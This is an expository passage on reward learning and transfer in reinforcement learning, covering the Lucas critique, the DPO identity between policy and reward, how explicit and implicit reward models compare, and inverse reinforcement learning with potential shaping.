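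Psychologists have used the same distinction to study people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli. Either swap reverses the right choice, but someone who relies on stored predictions of what follows each stimulus can adjust only to the swapped rewards. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites work by Momennejad and colleagues, who found that people have this difficulty adjusting to changed transitions.

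### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied the same reasoning to forecasts of government policy. Forecasters were describing the behaviour of households and firms with equations fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that if people behave optimally, their behaviour depends on the conditions they expect, so a new government policy will change the equations.

For example, households may save most of a one-off tax rebate. If the government makes the rebate annual, they will probably spend much more of it, even though their preferences have not changed. The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. If a government tries to exploit it by keeping inflation high, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the relationship breaks down.

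In decision-process terms, people's preferences are the reward, their decision rules are the policy, and the government's policy is part of the dynamics. Grossman notes that, in general, if people take account of the processes that generate what they forecast, their decision rules depend on the parameters of those processes. To deal with this, Lucas's followers built models from tastes, technology and resources, treated these as stable, and recomputed the decision rules for each new government policy.

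Economics is more complicated than the river case because the government is planning too. After people adjust to its new policy, the government re-estimates its model and changes the policy again. In some economic models, this process never converges.

A more basic objection is that preferences may change as well. A blog post, *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), calls it amazing that anyone thinks a model is immune to the critique because it is supposedly built only on tastes, technology and resources. Tastes can respond to policy. People who grow up under a smoking ban may come to dislike smoke, in which case lifting the ban would not bring back the old demand for cigarettes.

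One can always keep the reward function fixed by including whatever changes in the state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* models an animal's hunger and thirst as changing weights on food and water, but one could instead keep a single reward function and include hunger and thirst in the state. The same works for smokers if the state includes what they are used to. However, the modeller then has to know how tastes develop and what people will value in states that nobody has yet been in, so treating the reward as stable no longer helps much with prediction.

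### One reward for several environments

Transferring a reward also requires that a single reward can express the task both before and after the change. Abel and colleagues study a designer who wants one reward for a task that an agent may have to carry out in any of several environments. If such a reward exists, it is easy to find with a single linear program that combines the linear inequalities from each environment. But they prove that such a reward may not exist, even if the task can be expressed by a reward in each environment separately.

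The proof uses only two rooms and two actions, and the agent, Bob, is equally likely to start in either room. In the first environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other room. In the second, these effects are swapped. In both, Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2.

In the first environment, this policy leads Bob to room 1 and keeps him there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 makes it optimal. In the second, the same policy does this with room 2, so the rewards have to be reversed. No reward function on states works for both environments, because room 1 would have to be both better and worse than room 2.

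Abel and colleagues prove this only for rewards on states and suspect that similar cases exist for the other forms of reward. Their own example does not extend to those forms, because Alice could reward Bob for each action she wants, which amounts to giving him the policy. But another example shows that similar cases do exist.

Suppose a hall has two exits, left and right. One leads outside and the other to a back room, where Bob turns left or right again and the episode ends. Two buildings have this layout and the same back room, but the exits from the hall are swapped between them. Alice ranks "left in both rooms" above "right in the hall, left in the back room", and "right in both rooms" above "left in the hall, right in the back room".

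In the building where left leads to the back room, her first ranking means going in and turning left is better than leaving, and her second means leaving is better than going in and turning right. So a left turn in the back room must earn more than a right turn. In the other building, the same rankings require a right turn in the back room to earn more. No reward function satisfies both requirements, even one that depends on the whole transition.

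Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. This is true if the task is a fixed set or ranking of policies. But the transfer argument is about tasks in which outcomes keep their value but the right actions may change. If Alice just wants Bob to be in room 1, a reward of 1 for room 1 works in both original environments, even though Bob takes different actions to get there in each.

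Goals about outcomes can still go wrong. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The agent can choose between two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step before it reaches the goal. The second avoids all bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent gets stuck in one forever. The second action is right for any p below 1, because the first has no chance of success.

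Let the reward be 1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Being stuck forever counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 discounted steps, so the second action leads to 5p bad steps on average, compared with exactly one for the first. Working through the values, the second action is better if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. From p = 0.2 upwards, the left-hand side is zero or negative for every penalty, so none works. A designer who tested the reward only at p = 0.1 would see the right behaviour and have no warning that the same reward fails at p = 0.3.

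The reward depends on the number of bad steps, but the task is to avoid them entirely. If the state also records whether the agent has been in a bad state, the designer can reward reaching the goal only when it has not. The first action then has a value of zero, and the second is better for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues generate such memory automatically from formulas in a variant of temporal logic. With this memory, the task has a reward that transfers, so what the designer includes in the state can matter as much as the reward values.

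### Rewards for agents with limited planning

Even if a reward expresses the task in every environment, a real agent may be unable to find the best policy for it. If the robot at the river looks only one step ahead, it compares 20p − 10 for the bridge with 0 for the road. In the rain, 20p − 10 is 4, so the robot crosses the bridge.

The designer could fix this by adding a reward of 9 for setting off down the road, and the robot would then choose correctly in any weather. But 9 is the right value only for the road's current length. If a diversion makes the road four steps longer than the bridge, the road is worth only 6.6. With p = 0.9 the bridge is worth 8, so the robot should take the bridge, but the added reward of 9 sends it down the road.

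Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed a general account of such cases. They noticed that a reward function has two roles: the designer uses it to evaluate behaviour, and the agent uses it to choose actions. Nothing requires the same function to do both. Guo and colleagues define the optimal internal reward as

R_i* = the R_i that maximises E[ U_o(h) ],

where h is the history that results when an agent guided by R_i acts in a given environment, and U_o(h) is how good that history is by the designer's objective reward. For an agent with no limits, the objective reward is always an optimal choice of R_i. For a limited agent, the best choice depends on the agent and the environment.

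Guo and colleagues tested this in a small maze, using a planner that looked only two steps ahead. Food appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and a shelter kept breaking and needed repair. The tasks differed in the reward for food and the penalty for a broken shelter. The agent planned with an internal reward, which was the objective reward plus a weighted term for visiting places it had not been to recently. The best weight tended to be positive when food mattered most, which encouraged exploration, and negative when the shelter mattered most. An agent that learned to predict a good starting weight for each new task, and then adjusted it, earned more reward than one that planned directly with the objective reward.

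In a second experiment, the agents routed packets through a network. In one set of tasks, the objective reward stayed the same and the dynamics changed only because the packets had new destinations. The agent that planned with the objective reward did worst, so keeping the reward and replanning is not always best. The agent that used the new dynamics to predict a new internal reward did best, ahead of an agent that reused the policy from the most similar earlier dynamics.

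This is weaker evidence for transferring rewards instead of policies than it may seem, because the internal reward in the routing experiment had a separate term for each combination of packet destination and action and could therefore represent any routing policy. The description of rewards as specifying what to do "but not how" fits the designer's objective, but these internal rewards also contained much information about how to route packets.

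## Whether the reward is a shorter description than the policy

On a map with a million squares and four directions of travel, a deterministic policy written as a table takes two million bits. The reward, "reach the goal and stay out of the river", takes one line, and would still take one line on a map a thousand times larger. This example fits Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "succinct".

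However, this compares a policy written as a table with a reward written as a sentence. As a table, a reward on states and actions has four entries per square, so it is longer than the policy. The reward sentence is short only because the state already records which squares are river. Policies can also have short descriptions, and "take the best route to the goal that avoids the river" is about as long as the reward sentence.

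For any task, given the dynamics and the discount factor, a policy can be described as "the policy that is optimal for this reward." This description is longer than the reward only by the length of a planning program. Conversely, a reward function that rewards each action the policy prescribes is barely longer than the policy. So if computation is unlimited and the dynamics are known, the shortest description of a policy and the shortest reward that singles it out have the same length, up to a fixed overhead. The reward can be meaningfully shorter only if computation is limited.

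With limited computation, the reward can be much simpler to represent than the optimal policy or its action values. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, in a broad class of decision processes, circuits whose depth stays constant as the problem grows can compute the reward and the dynamics at a manageable size, but need exponential size to compute the optimal action values. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs tasks in which the best action depends on whether a certificate exists (roughly, a puzzle solution that a computer can check quickly). Very simple circuits can compute the reward in these tasks, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm does it.

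The policy can also be much shorter than the reward. Suppose a night watchman walks past 1,000 doors and either checks or skips each one. He earns between £1 and £9 for each check, depending on the door, and nothing for skipping. The optimal policy is "always check", but the reward is a list of 1,000 amounts.

A flat reward of £1 per check would produce the same behaviour and is shorter than the list. But if a new rule allows only 100 checks a night, the watchman needs the list to pick the best doors, because the flat reward makes any 100 equally good. The shortest reward that explains some behaviour may therefore transfer worse than a longer one.

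### When the policy contains the reward

In language models, the policy and the reward can be the same network. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model.

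Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Their derivation uses these symbols:

- x is a prompt and y a complete response;
- r(x,y) is the reward for that response;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives it;
- π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training;
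- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference model towards responses with high rewards:

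π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy, and the expression recovers the reward from it.

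For example, let β = 1 and suppose two responses, A and B, each have probability 0.5 under the reference model. If A has a reward of log 3 and B has a reward of 0, then Z = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.75. The log ratios of the optimal policy to the reference model are then log 1.5 for A and log 0.5 for B. They differ by log 3, the same as the rewards, and adding log Z = log 2 to each recovers the original rewards.

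The policy alone doesn't determine Z(x), but Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the difference in reward between any two of them. Given the reference model and β, the policy and the reward therefore contain the same information, up to a constant for each prompt. We can calculate the size of every difference in reward from these probabilities, which we couldn't do from the robot's choice of the bridge.

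The constant also drops out of the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, because the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the reward with the log ratios and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as RLHF in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

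The identity also makes policies reusable in a way that seemed unique to rewards. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, its optimal policy's log ratios are the same weighted sum of the old policies' log ratios, up to a constant per prompt. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) use this in *PoEM* to approximate the policy for a new reward without further reinforcement learning. They report that policies trained on different rewards can often be combined this way even when the rewards are not weighted sums of one another.

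*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, as long as it never produces a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. This holds even for a badly trained model, so a language model's implicit reward need not be the one its developers intended. If the implicit reward is split among individual tokens, it is also determined only up to potential shaping.

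### Whether rewards are easier to learn

The identity is a problem for the claim that the reward is a shorter description than the policy, because a network that stores both cannot store one in fewer parameters than the other. The best reply is that two equivalent descriptions can still differ in how hard they are to learn. Computing the reward from the policy takes a logarithm, whereas computing the policy from the reward requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

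A reward model learns only from human comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and fitting a policy directly to the comparisons give the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models and policies under consideration can express the same rewards. The paper examines why training a reward model first still usually gives better results in practice.

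They tested this by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one group directly on human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network with an extra layer to output a score. The policy then generated 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new comparison for DPO. Both groups used the same optimiser and settings.

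With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained with the reward model had a win rate 10–12 percentage points higher, and this gap changed little with the number of human comparisons. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward is simpler than the policy, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In their maze example, learning what counts as success requires some examples of paths that reach the goal without going through a wall, while learning the policy directly requires examples that settle which way to turn in every cell.

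This is close to Ng and Russell's original argument. Swamy and colleagues point out that the original implicitly assumes there are far fewer candidate rewards than policies. The new version requires only that networks learn simple functions more easily than complicated ones, even when they can represent both.

Several results support the claim that the reward is a shorter description than the policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that the policy just benefits from more samples. Implicit reward models also predicted held-out human choices less accurately than explicit ones, which output a score directly. Swamy and colleagues explain that a policy's log-probabilities correspond to action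 values, so a network that learns them has to learn the results of planning as well as the goal.

Two other experiments were designed to remove the reward model's advantage. When the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, the reward model improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary, the reward model did not help. In that case, the reward is as complicated as the policy, because both have to encode the human summaries.

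The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model that has never seen the human summary can hardly predict the overlap with it, and a poor reward model would fail to help under almost any theory. The two-word test is more convincing, although it also replaced the human comparisons with GPT-4o's. All of these experiments concern summarisation, so they don't show how often rewards are simpler than policies in general.

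In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a theoretical case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF, which learns a reward first, needs far fewer samples than DPO, which learns the policy directly. They also show that when the models cannot represent the true reward or the optimal policy, either method can perform better, depending on which model is wrong and how.

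The evidence from demonstrations is also mixed. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from 4,000 demonstrations. Training it to copy them gave it a 50.1% win rate against the standard instruction-tuned version. Learning a reward from them and then training on that reward raised the win rate to 61.8%, but the gain came mainly from responses written for children, and responses for adults did not improve.

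### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar inputs

If the reward is easier to learn, an explicit reward model should also be more accurate on responses unlike those in its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found this in an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit and implicit reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference data sets, then tested them on that data set and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, about what chance would produce, and in over 90% on unfamiliar data, though there the implicit model's accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

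Such small differences can still add up during training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using each reward model to label the new responses. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrased responses, the explicit model remained perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

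An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing. Training an implicit reward model raises the probability of the particular words in the preferred responses. Since probabilities add up to 1, this can lower the probability of other words that mean the same thing. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

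On larger data sets, the picture was less one-sided. The table gives the average accuracy of six language models, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
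| Maths | Maths from another data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models performed better on new wording, but implicit models performed better when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. An explicit reward is therefore not the safer choice for every kind of unfamiliar input. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models do so well on a new subject.

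They also reject the version of the argument from simplicity that says an implicit reward model is less accurate because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. A correct response needs only a higher probability relative to the reference model, and this probability can still be tiny. If it rises from 10^-12 to 10^-10, the implicit reward goes up a lot, but the model will still almost never give the response.

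To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model was 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly ahead of the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not produce any correct cycles. A policy can therefore be much better at scoring responses through its implicit reward than at producing them. This does not refute Swamy and colleagues, whose main result concerns the quality of the trained policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing good responses may explain differences in that quality.

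More recent comparisons are harder to interpret. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.4 on average, against 70.0 for a leading explicit model of the same size. The two were trained on different data, so the way they compute rewards may account for only part of the gap. A practical advantage of implicit rewards is that they can supply feedback on individual steps when people have labelled only whole responses, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) explains.

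### What can change for a language model

The argument for transferring rewards concerns new dynamics, but the dynamics are very simple when a language model answers a single prompt. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. These dynamics are deterministic, fully known and the same for every model with the same vocabulary, so "transfer" in this setting usually means something other than transfer to new dynamics.

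New prompts change where the agent starts. *MASPRM* (2025) describes a reward model that guides a search through possible solutions. A version trained on easier maths problems raised accuracy on a harder set from 42.5% to 47.9%, and one trained on the harder set itself raised it to 51.8%, so about half of the benefit carried over.

A reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on. A new base model changes which responses the reward model has to score, so the scores may become less reliable even though the standard for a good response stays the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on its benchmark and at choosing the best of several responses. They did less well when used to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

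*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a similar problem. A reward model trained on responses from a small Qwen model helped improve that model. Reward models trained on responses from a weaker Llama model or a stronger Qwen model became better at judging responses like those in their own training data, but did not improve the small model. MASPRM is a partial counterexample. A version trained on Qwen outputs also helped Llama agents, whose accuracy was 8.7 to 13 points higher when MASPRM guided their search than when their own probabilities did.

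One possible explanation is that MASPRM only chose among steps the agents proposed, without changing the agents. Training demands more of a reward model, because the policy moves towards whatever responses the model overrates. If this explanation is right, a reward model can be good enough to select responses from a new policy without being good enough to train it.

Tools add new dynamics because when a language model searches the web or runs a program, the result becomes part of the state, and the model may not be able to predict it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) extends DPO to this setting and shows that the identity between policy and reward gains an extra term if the results are random. This term measures how much better the results were than the model could have expected. It is zero if the text so far determines the result, as it usually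 does when the model runs code to solve a maths problem.

The value of using a search engine depends on how often searches succeed. Suppose a well-sourced answer earns a reward of 1, an answer from memory earns 0.6 and a failed search earns nothing. If 90% of searches succeed, searching is worth 0.9, and the implicit reward of a policy trained under these conditions is 0.3 higher for searching than for answering from memory. If the search engine gets worse and only 40% of searches succeed, searching is worth 0.2 less than answering from memory, but the old policy's implicit reward is still 0.3 higher for searching. An explicit reward model that scores only the outcome would still be correct, and developers could use it to train a new policy.

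## Recovering the reward from observed behaviour

Someone who wants to know what a driver cares about usually has only the driving to go on, whereas developers of language models can ask people which of two responses they prefer. Drivers don't know their own reward function in a form an algorithm could use. Abbeel and Ng note that a highway driver has to balance things such as keeping a safe following distance, driving at a reasonable speed, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and not changing lanes too often. Both can drive, but they doubt they could say how much each of these should count. The goal may be easy to put into English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm needs a number for each state.

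As in the example of the merging car, hand-written rewards leave things out, and engineers usually keep adjusting them until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng called the difficulty of writing rewards by hand a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning, based on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry. Engineers who adjust rewards this way are already reasoning from behaviour back to reward by eye, and inverse reinforcement learning does this systematically.

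### Ng and Russell's theorem

In the best case, the observer knows everything except the reward: the states, the actions, the dynamics, the discount factor and what the expert does in every state. Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make the expert's behaviour optimal in this case.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. To keep the notation simple, number the actions in each state so that the expert always takes a1. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities P(s'|s,a). The derivation, which Cevher (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, starts from the Bellman conditions:

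1. The value of following the expert's policy satisfies V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Taking action a once and then following the expert's policy is worth R + γP_a V.
3. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no such departure improves on it. (If none does, V solves the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution.) So R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V in every state, for every other action a.
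4. R cancels. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 in every component, for every other action a.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its row for state s gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state when the expert starts from s. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when the next states a1 leads to are, on average, at least as valuable under the expert's policy as those any other action leads to. The immediate reward cancels only because R depends on the state alone. If rewards also depended on actions, the difference in immediate reward would stay in the inequality.

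Each inequality is linear in R. With 20 states and three actions there are 40 inequalities, and the feasible reward set consists of the rewards that satisfy all of them. The sum of any two rewards in this set is also in the set, as is any positive multiple of either.

R = 0 is always in the set, because an agent that gets no reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any other policy. So is any reward that is the same in every state, including the one that represents the end of an episode. These rewards make every policy optimal, so they are useless as explanations, but the behaviour alone can't rule them out.

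Sometimes constant rewards are the only ones that fit the observed behaviour. Suppose an agent can either stay in its room or move to the other one, and it always moves. Leaving room 1 is optimal only if room 2 is at least as valuable, and vice versa, so the rooms must be equally valuable and so have the same reward. If the agent is a person pacing for exercise, a reward for each move would explain the behaviour, but a reward that depends only on which room the person is in cannot.

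Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify problems by how clearly a reward can separate the expert's action from the others. One class contains problems in which no nonzero reward makes the expert's policy optimal. This class is empty when the discount factor is below 1, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, but the pacing agent comes close to belonging to it.

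Their classification is more useful for an observer who has to estimate the dynamics from data. They show that if some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than the alternatives in every state, an observer with enough data can find a reward that also makes the policy optimal under the true dynamics. The amount of data needed grows with 1/β², where β measures the size of the advantage. If every reward leaves the expert's action at best tied with another, no finite amount of data is enough, because the smallest error in the estimated dynamics can lead the observer to a reward that favours the other action.

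### Choosing one reward with a linear program

The theorem leaves the observer with a large set of rewards and no way to choose between them. Ng and Russell's solution was to choose the reward that makes the expert's decisions look as clearly right as possible. For each state, define the margin as the smallest component for that state, over the other actions a, of

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

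This is how much more valuable the next state is, on average, after the expert's action than after the next best one. The program then maximises

(sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states),

subject to the inequalities in the theorem and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state.

The margin rules out R = 0 unless λ is large, since a reward of zero has no margin. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every margin, so without a limit there might be no maximum. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states, which Ng and Russell regard as simpler. As The Gradient explains, a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

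Linear programming solves this efficiently, but the theorem does not imply that the expert's true reward has large margins or few nonzero entries. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* itself calls these criteria heuristics, and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that make the solution unique.

### What the choice of the bridge reveals

Suppose an observer watches the robot at the river in dry weather and sees it take the bridge every time. The observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor, but not the reward g for reaching the goal or the reward w for falling in the river. If the robot's policy is optimal, the earlier condition for choosing the bridge must hold, with ties now allowed:

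0.98g + 0.02w ≥ 0.9g, that is, w ≥ −4g.

The true rewards, g = 10 and w = −10, satisfy this, but so do many others:

- With g = 0 and w = 0, the robot is indifferent and happens to take the bridge.
- With g = 0 and w = 1, it doesn't care about the goal but likes falling in the river, and the bridge is the only route that offers a chance of this.
- With g = −1 and w = 5, it dislikes reaching the goal, but the small chance of a swim makes the bridge the better of two bad options.

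The line w = −4g passes through the origin and divides the plane of possible rewards (g, w) in half, so watching the robot has eliminated exactly half of them. Watching it take the bridge another thousand times in the same weather would eliminate no more, because a perfect expert always makes the same choice.

The observer has also assumed that the road has a reward of zero. If being halfway along the road has a reward of h instead, the condition becomes w ≥ −4g + 50h. A robot that hates the river (w = −40) and has no interest in the goal (g = 0) would still take the bridge if it slightly disliked the road (h = −1).

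Ng and Russell's program does not find the true reward here. With h fixed at 0, the margin at the start is 0.08g + 0.02w, and the other states contribute nothing. Suppose R_max is 10. If λ is below 0.02, the program sets both g and w to 10, so falling in the river earns the same reward as reaching the goal. If λ is between 0.02 and 0.08, it gives g = 10 and w = 0. If λ is above 0.08, both are 0. No value of λ gives w = −10, because a negative w reduces the margin.

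The program can assign reward to any consequence of the expert's choice, including the risks the expert accepted. If h is also free, the margin becomes 0.08g + 0.02w − h, and for any λ between 0.08 and 1 the program recovers a reward function whose only nonzero term is a penalty for the road.

Later methods use similar criteria. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) avoids useless solutions such as R = 0 by maximising the difference in total reward between the expert and a policy that is probably bad, such as choosing actions at random. In its experiments, a small number of bad trajectories was enough to find a reward that separates the expert from the bad policy. This criterion has the same problem in the river example. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss falls short of the expert's total reward by half as much as one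 that always takes the road, so with the same limits on g and w, the best choice is again 10 for both.

### Potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity does not depend on the particular river or weather. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how to help a learner by adding rewards for progress. Careless additions can backfire. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back can do very well by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues found a kind of extra reward that never causes this problem.

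Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode has ended. Then add to the reward for every transition

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s0, s1, s2, …, the first step adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0). The second adds γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s1) cancels the γΦ(s1) from the first step. Each later step cancels the term left by the one before, and in the end only −Φ(s0) remains.

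The total discounted shaping reward depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions. Potential shaping therefore lowers every action value Q(s,a) by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in that state. The actions keep the same ranking, so the optimal policies don't change.

For example, let Φ be 5 at the halfway point on the road and 0 everywhere else. The robot now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for setting off down the road and 10 − 5 = 5 for completing it. The road is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it is rewarded partly for setting off or only for arriving.

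Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics are unknown. With known dynamics, many other changes preserve them too. For example, raising the river reward from −10 to 10 increases the bridge's advantage over the road from 0.6 to 1, so it is not potential shaping, but in dry weather a perfect robot takes the bridge either way. Watching a perfect expert in one environment therefore leaves much more ambiguity about the reward than potential shaping alone would produce.

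### Experts that sometimes choose the worse action

Suppose instead that the robot takes the bridge on only 65% of its dry-weather trips. If the observer knows how the robot's choices depend on its reward, they can learn much more from this behaviour, even though the robot often chooses the inferior route.

The usual assumption is that the expert is soft-optimal. Such an expert maximises the expected discounted sum of

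r(s,a) + τH(π(·|s)),

where H is the entropy of its choice in state s. Entropy is zero when the expert always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature τ sets how much randomness counts compared with reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the most popular formulation of the problem, relies on this model of the expert.

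Three equations describe the soft-optimal policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')]

v(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), summed over actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/τ).

Here v(s) is the highest value the expert can achieve from s, and Q includes both the rewards and the later bonuses for randomness. As τ approaches 0, v(s) approaches the highest action value and the expert becomes a perfect maximiser.

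Taking the logarithm of the third equation gives Q(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the first gives

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also prove the converse, that for any function v, this formula gives a reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal. If r is defined by the formula for a given v, then r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] equals τ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this for Q in the second equation gives τ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/τ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equations, and the third one gives the observed policy. The same shrinking argument that applies to the ordinary Bellman equation shows that the solution is unique.

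The formula therefore describes the whole feasible reward set, with one free number for each state. For example, a reward defined on 20 states and three actions has 60 entries. The observed probabilities supply 40 independent numbers, two per state, because the third probability in each state follows from the other two. The other 20 numbers are the values of v.

The expression v(s) − γE[v(s')] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe the reward of a soft-optimal expert as identifiable up to potential shaping. They credit this result to Cao and colleagues and to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The identity behind direct preference optimization has the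 same structure, with the unknown constant for each prompt in the role of v. (If the reward may also depend on the next state, the policy leaves more undetermined, as Skalse and Abate stress, and this matters once the dynamics change.)

Cao and colleagues explain that ambiguity remains because an action value combines the immediate reward with how much the agent values the states that follow. The policy shows how actions compare overall, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the later states.

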